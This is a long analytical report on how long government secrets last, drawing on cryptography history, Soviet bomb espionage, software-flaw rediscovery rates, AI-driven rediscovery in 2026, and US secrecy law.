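This secret may have lasted so much longer than public-key cryptography partly because few outsiders had any reason to look for this particular attack, whereas Diffie and Hellman were already trying to solve the problem that Ellis had solved. Steve Bellovin, a researcher at Bell Labs, told the New York Times in 1997, "The answer is the easy part. Asking the question is the hard part." His remark was about the origins of public-key cryptography, but it fits DES even better.

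### The atomic bomb

Soviet spies obtained the main atomic secrets within months, but the Soviet Union took years to use them. In July 1941, a British committee concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Its report reached Moscow in October through the Soviet agent John Cairncross, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

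The Soviet Union didn't act on the report at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, who would lead the Soviet project, didn't see the report until late 1942, when he learned from it that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought.

Soviet physicists had been working on the question themselves. In 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, close to the British figure. Both groups had started from a 1940 paper by the physicist Rudolf Peierls. Another Soviet scientist, V. A. Maslov, proposed military work on atomic energy to the defence commissar in February 1941, months before the British report (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

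The design leaked even faster. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first American test, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was essentially a copy.

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb. The project had hardly any uranium in 1945 and later had to close its first plutonium reactor for a year. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built one without the stolen information, but more slowly.

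The stolen bomb design mattered less to Stalin than Hiroshima did. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only a modest expansion of the Soviet bomb project. Stalin made it a top priority two weeks after the Americans used a bomb and showed everyone that it worked.

### Flerov and the silent journals

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving as a Soviet army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign science journals. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's profile of him.

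Flerov had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he knew the field well enough to notice the gap. Kurchatov's assistant Igor Golovin later said that American silence about this discovery helped to convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed (quoted by the science bookseller J. F. Ptak from a book by the weapons physicist Herbert York).

American physicists withheld papers during the Second World War. APS News (2024) describes an April 1946 appeal for the release of this research.

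It is hard to tell how much difference Flerov's letter made. In Holloway's account, Stalin's order of September 1942 to look into a uranium bomb followed intelligence about German work. Flerov could infer from the missing articles only that a programme probably existed, not how to build anything. But people keeping a secret may want to hide the subject of their research as well as the result, and a sudden stop in publication can reveal the subject. An AI company that published widely in mathematics and then stopped in one field would give outsiders the same kind of clue.

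### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion fuel. In the design the United States adopted, radiation from the atomic bomb compresses the fuel in a separate part of the weapon. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller set out this two-stage principle in a secret report on March 9, 1951. The first full test, on November 1, 1952, released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, but the device was too cumbersome to use as a weapon (Goncharov, 1997, *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*).

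Espionage helped the Soviet Union much less this time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an earlier American design, which American calculations in 1950 showed would not work.

Soviet officials gave that information to one team and withheld it from another, which included Andrei Sakharov. He came up with a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. Teller had proposed something similar in August 1946, and Holloway sees no evidence that spying contributed to Sakharov's version. So this rediscovery took two or three years. The Soviet Union tested the layered bomb on August 12, 1953, and it yielded 400 kilotons. It was far weaker than the American device, but an aircraft could carry it (Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response*).

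When the United States first tested the two-stage design in 1952, Soviet leaders didn't know how powerful the explosion was and weren't even sure that it involved fusion. By the spring of 1954, Soviet aircraft were collecting radioactive debris from new American tests, and scientists could confirm that these involved fusion. Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues then found the two-stage principle and tested it in November 1955, less than five years after Ulam and Teller's report and three years after the first American test.

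Holloway thinks the Soviet scientists worked out the design alone. Just before the test, Kurchatov and others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they didn't know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it likely because of the size of the American explosions. The letter doesn't read as if its writers had stolen the design. Still, they knew that much larger explosions were possible, and therefore that a better design existed. Fuchs had also helped to invent an early form of radiation compression in 1946, so some American influence is hard to rule out.

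Other countries took longer. Britain tested a two-stage bomb in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. China's sixteen-year lag reflects its late start as much as the difficulty of finding the principle, because it had no atomic bomb to ignite a two-stage bomb until 1964. The Department of Energy officially confirmed the principle in 1979, after all five countries had two-stage bombs.

### The one-year estimate

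A task force on secrecy at the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, estimated how long secrets last. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the group, which included Teller and other scientists who knew much of this history firsthand. The group thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and that it was "more reasonable to assume" others would have it in as little as one.

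The report offers no data for that estimate, though people often quote it as a finding. Elsewhere the task force says one may "guess" that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but that nobody should rely on vital information staying secret for more than one year. The one-year figure is closer to cautious planning advice than to a forecast.

The task force also thought the Pentagon could classify perhaps 90% less technical information. It argued that research and early development should mostly be open because a competent rival can easily rediscover the results. It would still have classified detailed designs and manufacturing methods, war plans, and major weaknesses in working systems, especially unfixed ones. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 belong to that last group.

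The one-year figure looks too short for mathematics. The report claimed that nobody had ever managed to keep "the truly important discoveries" secret. When the task force finished in July 1970, Ellis's paper was six months old and would stay secret for another six years. The IBM team's attack later stayed secret for more than three times the five years that the task force thought unlikely.

Experts have disagreed since the 1940s about how long secrets can be kept. Arvin Quist, a classification specialist at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, collected their views in *Security Classification of Information*. By 1946 the military journalist Hanson Baldwin was arguing that "no military secrets can long be kept". Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, said in 1948 that this kind of argument "flies in the face of the facts" and pointed to a method of detecting submarines that had stayed secret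 when it mattered. In 1974 John Foster, a former Pentagon research director, said that no formula could give the right number of years.

Quist thought that how long a secret lasts depends on the field. Conventional weapons technology in some areas becomes obsolete in about five years, whereas some nuclear information had stayed classified for more than forty. The nuclear example only weakly supports Bush, because a document can stay classified long after a rival has learned what is in it. For scientific secrets, Quist thought the time depended mainly on how fast the field was moving and how much effort rivals put into it.

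Quist also tried to estimate the risk of leaks. In most of his scenarios, the chance that a secret reaches an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. In one, it rises with the square of that number, because colleagues talk where others can overhear, and twice as many people can have about four times as many conversations. If he is right, an AI discovery that only a handful of people have seen may leak less readily than the atomic bomb did, though others could still discover it independently.

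### The secrets missing from the record

These cases are all public because someone eventually disclosed them. They are a biased sample, since no outsider can list the secrets that governments still keep.

Suppose a government made 100 discoveries at once, and outsiders had a 10% chance each year of finding any given one. On average, a secret would last ten years. But a historian who looked after ten years would know of about 65 rediscoveries and would calculate an average lag of less than five years, because the roughly 35 discoveries that were still secret would be missing from the data.

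The history of public-key cryptography may be incomplete. Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed that the agency had discovered it in the early 1970s. Campbell says that nobody has verified this and that Inman may have been thinking of British work shared with the NSA. If the NSA did discover it before Ellis, the secret lasted longer than Ellis's dates suggest.

The discoveries that are still secret may include little pure mathematics. Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ wouldn't solve the Riemann hypothesis and keep it to itself, because it was interested in applications. But his remark was only about GCHQ, so it is weak evidence about other agencies.

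The known cases can also make secrets seem to last longer than they do. For the cryptographic discoveries, the recorded period of secrecy ends when academics published them. If a Soviet codebreaker had found the same attack in 1980, he would have kept quiet, and the Americans would still have believed that only they knew it. Bomgardner reports that in 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that outsiders would spread ideas known "(as we suppose) only to us", and Kibler was right to add the qualification. Historians also tend to write about important discoveries, so their accounts are unlikely to include a minor technical secret that leaked within weeks.

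Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so an average of the known lags would mean little. Measured rediscovery rates avoid only part of the problem.

### The lags compared

The table shows the time from the holder's discovery to the first documented date on which a rival or the public had the result. For hydrogen bombs, the dates are those of each country's first two-stage test, so the rival had the idea somewhat earlier. The last two rows, both from astronomy, cover laser guide stars, which help telescopes correct for atmospheric blurring, and the gamma-ray bursts that American Vela satellites detected while monitoring for nuclear tests.

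| Discovery | Holder had it | Others had it | Lag | How the secret ended | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography (Ellis) | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | Rediscovery | December 1997 |
| Factoring method, now RSA (Cocks) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | Rediscovery | December 1997 |
| Key exchange (Williamson) | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2.8 years | Rediscovery | December 1997 |
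| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years | Rediscovery | May 1994 |
| British finding that an atomic bomb was feasible | July 1941 | October 1941 | 3 months | Espionage | August 1945 |
| Plutonium bomb design | By June 1945 | June 1945 | Almost none | Espionage | August 1945 |
| Working plutonium bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4.1 years | Stolen design, Soviet production | August 1945 |
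| Two-stage hydrogen bomb: Soviet Union | March 1951 | November 1955 | 4.7 years | Rediscovery, with clues from American tests | 1979 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb: Britain | March 1951 | 1957 | About 6.5 years | Mostly its own work | 1979 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb: China | March 1951 | 1967 | About 16 years | Mostly its own work | 1979 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb: France | March 1951 | 1968 | About 17 years | Mostly its own work | 1979 |
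| Laser guide stars | 1982 | 1985 | About 3 years | Rediscovery | 1991 |
| Gamma-ray bursts | 1967 | 1973 | About 6 years | The discoverers published | 1973 |

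## How fast do rivals rediscover a result, and does AI change that?

The known cases of lost secrets are too few and too unusual to give a reliable rate. Researchers have more data on how often scientists reach the same result independently and how often two people find the same flaw in a program. For an ordinary scientific result, the chance of a second discovery seems to be no more than 2–3% a year, but it is much higher for results that many people are looking for. In 2026, software maintainers began to see separate groups using AI tools report the same flaw within days of each other.

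### How often do scientists make the same discovery?

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that almost any discovery could have been a "multiple", a result that several people reach independently. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes his hypothesis that "discoveries in science are, in principle, potential multiples". If Merton was right, a government that hides a result can expect someone else to find it eventually.

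The mathematicians Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found what we now call the Bernoulli numbers, and their books came out in 1712 and 1713. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved a founding theorem about which problems are hard for computers to solve, and Leonid Levin in Moscow proved a roughly equivalent result at about the same time.

Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that start from a whole population of results. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten is about 2.5% per project. Structural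 biologists deposit protein structures in a shared databank before they publish, so others can later see who was working on what. Two or more teams independently solved 2.9% of the proteins in it. Disputes over who invented something first involved only about 0.02% of American patent applications.

Clancy calculates that if a project takes a year and the 2–3% risk stays constant, the chance that nobody else publishes the result in the next twenty years is between 54% and 67%. On these numbers, Merton was wrong about most discoveries, at least on any timescale that matters to a government.

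But important results attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the databank drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the risk of rediscovery for an important result is 10% a year, the chance that nobody else finds it in twenty years falls to 12%. Governments mostly hide results that look useful, and rivals will probably look for those too, so 10% seems a better starting guess for a secret breakthrough than 2–3%. Results whose importance nobody can see in advance, such as differential cryptanalysis, are exceptions because few people look for them.

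The Cold War provided an accidental test of rediscovery by keeping American and Soviet mathematicians partly apart for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet it is far from clear that American mathematics improved much once the isolation ended. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that both sides may have found them independently.

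### Do breakthroughs come in groups?

In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu tested Merton's idea on a much larger scale. They used the disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. The index is 1 if later papers cite the new paper but none of its references, and −1 if they always cite both.

Li and colleagues searched a database of more than 40 million journal articles and picked 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2. They then looked for papers that had displaced the same earlier work and treated these as multiples. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper and reached equivalent results in 1936 and 1937.

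In Merton's mathematical model, discoveries arrive independently at a steady average rate, so large groups of co-discoverers should almost never occur. Li and colleagues found more large groups than the model allows, both in their own data and in three older collections. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but that the number of co-discoverers doesn't follow Merton's formula. The second conclusion may be more useful to a government with a secret. A few problems attract far more discoverers than average, so an average rediscovery rate is a poor guide to any one result.

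The method can't show that two discoveries were independent. Li and colleagues count two papers on DNA as multiples, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory. The study also doesn't measure the time between discoveries, so it gives no rediscovery rate.

The index is fragile. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a single citation can move a paper's score from 1 to −1, which can happen when one co-discoverer cites the other. The ten landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with the study's own measure were all part of a simultaneous or jointly published discovery. So Li and colleagues have probably missed some real multiples and counted some false ones.

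Whitty's examples suggest that a second discovery is more likely when a published idea makes a problem tractable for everyone. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers, both relying on a breakthrough from 2005. A second discovery is less likely when a proof depends on difficult methods that only a small group has mastered, because the members usually coordinate and outsiders can't compete. AI may help outsiders compete, because a model trained on the literature can use specialised methods without years of study.

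### Measured rates for software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about. Spy agencies collect zero-days to break into computers. Companies record who reported each flaw and when, so flaws are the best-measured kind of secret, although a flaw is usually a much smaller discovery than a new attack on a cipher.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon describes how RAND, an American research institute, measured how often outsiders find and publish software flaws that a group is keeping secret. RAND obtained records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits, or working attacks, from a private group that it treated as a stand-in for a state's hackers. At the end of each year, the researchers counted how many of the group's secret flaws outsiders had found and made public. They then removed those flaws and added the group's new finds before the next year's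 count. The median share was 5.7% a year.

RAND's other figures suggest a higher rate. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, and a quarter became public within about 18 months. A constant risk of 5.7% a year would give an average of about 17 years, while an average of 6.9 years implies a constant risk of about 13.5% a year. Part of the difference is probably because the 5.7% is a median, which gives little weight to the worst years. A flaw can also become public without anyone rediscovering it.

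In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws in four open-source programs and counted how many someone else had also reported. For the three largest programs, they found rediscovery rates two to four times RAND's headline figure.

| Flaws | Number | Found again within 90 days or three months | Overall rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 207 | 0.87% | 5.7% a year |
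| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | Not given | 14.0% |
| Android (phone software) | 352 | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | Not given | 3.5% |

Herr and colleagues revised these figures in October 2017. They removed duplicates that Google's testing software had generated, which lowered the rates for Chrome. They also dropped a suggestion from their first version, published that July, that rediscovery of American secrets might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

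The two studies differ partly because they cover different flaws. RAND's group kept flaws that could be used in an attack, and these may be harder to find than the average serious flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that pays people to find flaws, told Herr and colleagues that the most severe flaws in its records had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

RAND also counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public. If a Russian agency had found one and kept it secret, RAND would have counted it as not rediscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that public rediscovery isn't quite what critics of government hoarding care about. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would be better, but governments are unlikely to share theirs.

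Herr and colleagues could usually observe duplicates only until the software's maker published a fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Their rediscovery rates are therefore too low. Incomplete records can also lower the rates. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

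Their method can also exaggerate the risk to an older secret. More than 60% of the second reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first. If Android's first-month rate of 13.9% had continued, people would have found 83% of its flaws again within a year, instead of 21.9%. Many of these flaws were probably in places that several people were searching at the time. Researchers also watch where well-known colleagues are finding flaws and look there too, so some of these rediscoveries weren't fully independent.

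Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, also disagrees with RAND. He said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average zero-day lasts about a year and none lasts more than three years.

For the years before AI tools, 5.7% looks like a low estimate and 22% a high one. RAND's average lifetime and the rates for the two browsers suggest a rate between 10% and 15% a year. But nobody has measured the chance that a particular rival finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it.

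### Duplicate reports in 2026

By 2026, maintainers of open-source software were seeing flaws rediscovered much faster. Maintainers usually keep a reported flaw secret for a short period, called an embargo, while they write a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Clemens Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, replied that the Linux team was seeing the same thing "within a few days".

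Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May of "enormous duplication", because many people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. He called flaws that AI tools detect "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. That month, two parties found the same Linux flaw in parallel, and the details came out before the embargo ended, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

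More searching explains part of this. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that security reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than twice the earlier rate. Their quality had also improved.

These accounts don't give a rediscovery rate, because a maintainer who complains about duplicates isn't counting the flaws that only one person found. They also cover only flaws that someone chose to report. The flaws that are hardest to find, which a spy agency would most want, may be rediscovered at a different rate.

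Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *HoF-Bench*. They work for AISLE, a company whose AI system has found hundreds of flaws in well-known software. They took 95 of these and tested whether ten small, cheap AI models could find them again. A separate model graded the answers, counting one as correct only if it identified the same piece of code, cause, method of attack and harm. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts, and all ten together found 85.

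The test was easier than a real search because Simecek and colleagues told each model which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code. A rival that knew nothing about a flaw would have to search the whole program. Still, the result suggests that a cheap model can often repeat a discovery once someone tells it where to look.

### A simple model of how long secrets last

Suppose that outsiders find a secret at a constant rate of h per year. The probability that it is still secret after t years is e^(−ht). Half of such secrets are no longer secret after 0.693/h years, the half-life, and the mean lifetime is 1/h years. When h is small, it is nearly the same as the chance of discovery per year. RAND's 5.7% a year gives a half-life of about 12 years, and 15% a year gives about 4.

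With AI, a rival may have to catch up first, so the model also needs the capability gap, g. Suppose that n rivals all trail by g, and that once they catch up, each finds the result at a rate of r per year. The secret ends when the first of them succeeds. If they work independently, their rates add up to nr and the average wait is 1/(nr). The mean secrecy lifetime is then:

g + 1/(nr)

For example, suppose the gap is three months and each of four rivals would take two years on average once it had caught up. Then r is 0.5, nr is 2 and the average wait is six months. Adding the gap gives a mean lifetime of nine months. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real secret.

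With eight rivals, the mean lifetime falls to six months. With a single rival that would need ten years, it rises to ten years and three months, so the capability gap hardly matters. If many rivals can all find the result as soon as they catch up, the gap accounts for almost all of the lifetime.

The mean also hides a lot of luck. In the nine-month example, about 5% of the secrets would last longer than 21 months.

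The most uncertain input is r, because it depends on both whether a rival thinks to ask the question and whether its AI can answer it. Every rival knows to ask about a famous open problem, but they may go years without thinking to ask about an obscure weakness in one country's radar.

### Why AI may shorten secrecy

In public comparisons, the capability gap is a few months. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. Epoch's figure is probably the better guide for secrets about codes and software. Using 6.5 months in the example above would raise the mean lifetime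 from nine months to just over a year.

Once a rival has an equally good model, trying a question can be very cheap. The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, running the model on all of the roughly 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Most governments could afford that, so a rival could try every problem instead of guessing which ones were promising.

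Two proofs from July 2026 show how quickly rivals can reach the same result. *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, 2026) reports that the two papers went online as submissions three hours apart. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, had tried to solve it a couple of years earlier. After hearing a speaker raise it again at a research institute in Berkeley, he gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a new OpenAI model. Amit Sahai of UCLA had heard the same question there, and he and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara gave it to the same model.

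Ragavan checked the model's work every two hours and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai used a UCLA system that helps models to develop and criticise their own solutions. Both papers credit the model with the main ideas. Ananth said that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". If many researchers do this, a result that one group hides may stay secret only until someone else hears the question and gives it to a model.

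This is one case, and people noticed it because it was so unusual. Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in encryption, which may be another case, but the companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

Rivals can also close the capability gap without doing all the research themselves. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial" scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). An unnamed US official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters, November 2026).

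Distillation helps a rival build a system that could find a secret result itself, but it doesn't reveal the result unless the model gives it away in an answer. It requires access to the stronger model, so a company can prevent it by keeping the model private. Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be worse, because the thief would close the gap at once and could ask the model anything.

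### How news of a result helps rivals

People search harder when they know there is something to find. OpenAI's model solved 372 problems, about 9% of those it tried. A rival that knew which ones could try only those, for about a tenth of the cost of trying the full list.

Something similar happened after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos, a model it had restricted to selected users, was finding serious software flaws. Vidoc, a security company, tested publicly available models on some of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed. It reported in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* that the models could reproduce key parts of the work. Because Vidoc already knew the flaws existed, its test shows how much easier rediscovery is after an announcement. It is much weaker evidence of how soon someone would have found the flaws without one.

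Another clue comes from security notices about JavaScript software. *X.js* (2026) looks at cases where maintainers fixed a flaw in a package and someone then reported another flaw of the same type in a later version. For AI agents and tools, there were 61 of these repeats, with a median gap of 11 days. In established libraries, the gap was typically years. The first notice may have led people to look for similar flaws, or programmers may have used AI to write the code and it kept making the same kind of mistake.

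A government that says nothing avoids most of this, but it can still reveal a secret by acting on it, as the NSA may have done by listing encryption methods to replace.

### Which secrets may still last?

Raschka and Epoch compared publicly available models, but the most valuable secrets will probably come from unreleased ones. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). If an internal model were six months ahead of the public ones, a rival six months behind the public ones would be a year behind the internal model. Chinese companies may also be holding back their best models, so the true gap could be close to the public one, but outsiders can't tell how large it is.

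A small test supports the idea that less capable models miss a lot. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, an older Chinese model, found none. Six flaws are too few to give a reliable success rate, and newer models would probably do better. Still, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 5 of its 18 attempts, so even a strong rival may need to try several times without knowing there is anything to find.

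Some results also need more computing than a rival can spare. OpenAI said its result on the zeta function didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues think it took far more than three hours. A country with few advanced chips could copy the results that need little computing and still lack the more demanding ones.

Results that depend on experiments should take rivals the longest to rediscover. AI can suggest a new alloy or warhead component in an afternoon, but someone still has to make and test it. Better software would have done little to speed up the Soviet plutonium bomb, which took four years even with a stolen design. For secrets like this, the model should also include the time a rival needs to build and test, which may be much longer than the capability gap.

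### Rivals with similar AI systems

The formula g + 1/(nr) assumes rivals search independently. AI systems don't, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and some developers also train their models on another model's answers. In the mailing-list discussion that Lang joined, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should expect any language model to give similar answers to similar questions.

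Ragavan's proof and Ananth and Sahai's don't meet the formula's requirement of statistical independence. Neither group had seen the other's work, but both used the same model and had heard the same question at the same place.

The ten cheap models in Simecek and colleagues' test tended to find and miss the same flaws. On average, each found 54% of the flaws when it also had an AI-written briefing on the code. If their successes had been unrelated, the chance that all ten missed a given flaw would have been less than one in a thousand, and the chance that all ten found it about one in 500. With 95 flaws, neither should have happened even once, but all ten models missed 11 of the flaws and found 21 others.

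Shared training is only part of the explanation, because some flaws are harder than others for anyone. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in programs written in C, a language in which memory errors are common. Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake to count ten models as ten independent rivals.

Similarity between AI systems affects a secret's lifetime in two ways. If the discoverer's AI found a result easily, a rival with a similar system will probably find it easily too, so r is high and the secret is short-lived. But if the rivals' systems all miss the same things, adding more rivals hardly shortens the secret's life. In the nine-month example, four rivals whose systems always succeeded or failed together would rediscover the result no faster than one. The average wait would be two years instead of six months, and the mean lifetime would be 27 months instead of nine.

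A stock of secrets will probably contain both kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals who have caught up take an average of one month to find each secret in one half of the stock and ten years to find each secret in the other half. The overall mean is about five years, but more than half of the secrets would be gone after one year, compared with 18% if every secret had a five-year mean. After that, the losses would slow because most of the remaining secrets would be the hard ones. A government that lost its first secrets quickly might wrongly conclude that it would soon lose the rest.

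Using several different models reduces the problem. Simecek and colleagues found that one attempt from each of the four best models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model alone. The difference is small, but a rival that wants to find what others have missed has a reason to build an AI system unlike theirs.

### Short-lived secrets can still make a large hoard

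It would be easy to conclude that if AI makes secrets short-lived, hoarding will stop mattering. That doesn't follow, because AI also produces more secrets. When discoveries arrive at a steady rate, the average size of the stock is:

discoveries per year × mean lifetime in years

A government that makes 2 discoveries a year and keeps each secret for ten years will hold about 20 secrets at any time, the same number as one that makes 40 a year and keeps each secret for six months.

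AI could leave the size of a government's hoard of secret discoveries unchanged. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of software flaws, treats AI as a factor k, set to 20 in its example, that multiplies the rate at which people find flaws. If AI speeds up a government and its rivals equally, the government makes k times as many discoveries but each stays secret for 1/k as long, so the two effects cancel out.

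Although both hoards would contain 20 secrets at a time, the first government would replace its secrets about once a decade and the second every six months. The second would have to use each secret quickly or lose the advantage. Over ten years it would hold some 400 different secrets, and it would have to decide whether to disclose a discovery 40 times a year, compared with twice a year for the first.

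In the same model, new code and updates also keep adding undiscovered flaws to software, so finding flaws faster won't necessarily exhaust the supply.

The balance depends on who gets better AI first. If one government's discoveries increase twentyfold while its rivals are still catching up, its secrets will last as long as before and its stock of them will grow. For a government that started with 2 discoveries a year, each staying secret for ten years, the stock would rise from 20 to nearly 60 in the first year. It would shrink again once rivals had similar systems. A country with a temporary lead in AI could therefore have its largest stock of secrets just before its rivals catch up.

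## What legal powers can keep an AI discovery secret?

A government can hoard discoveries only if it can stop the people who know about them from publishing. In the United States this is easy when a discovery comes from a government AI system or a government contract. Officials have much less power over a company that paid for its own research, unless the discovery concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear energy, or the company applies for a patent.

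Congress and past presidents wrote the main American secrecy rules long before AI systems could make discoveries. Officials now have to apply rules about documents, inventions and exports to an AI's output.

### Nuclear information

The government's strongest power comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers Restricted Data. This is information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the uranium and plutonium for them, or using those materials to generate energy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that most information is public until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone produces it. It stays secret until the government declassifies it.

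The Act binds everyone, including people who have never seen a classified document. Criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that others will use the information to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to disclose the information.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Zhang and Henderson think an AI model's answer could be Restricted Data in the same way, even if the model only combined published facts. If a company runs the model on its own computers and can filter its answers, perhaps only the answer would be secret. If anyone can download the model and extract the information, the weights might be secret too, and the developer could not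 recall them. This reading seems plausible, but Zhang and Henderson cite no case in which a court has applied the Atomic Energy Act to AI.

The rule is also awkward for the weapons laboratories. An AI agent searching the archive of old weapons research, as proposed in one of the Genesis challenges, could write down Restricted Data that no person has read. That text would already be legally secret, so the laboratory would have to guard everything the agent wrote until someone had checked it.

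### Classification by executive order

Almost all other classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and no later president appears to have replaced. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) still describes an executive order as the basis for nearly the whole system, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

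Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reproduces the order. An official with the right authority can classify information if all of these are true:

- the government owns it, controls it, or produced it (or someone else produced it for the government)
- it falls into a listed category, such as cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure, or scientific matters relating to national security
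- the official can describe the damage that disclosure would cause

The ownership condition matters most for AI. Discoveries from the Department of Energy's own platform meet it, as do those a contractor makes for the government, but discoveries a company makes for itself normally don't.

The official must set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, though key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for longer. If rivals can rediscover many AI results within months or a few years, the ten-year default will often keep results classified after rivals have found them.

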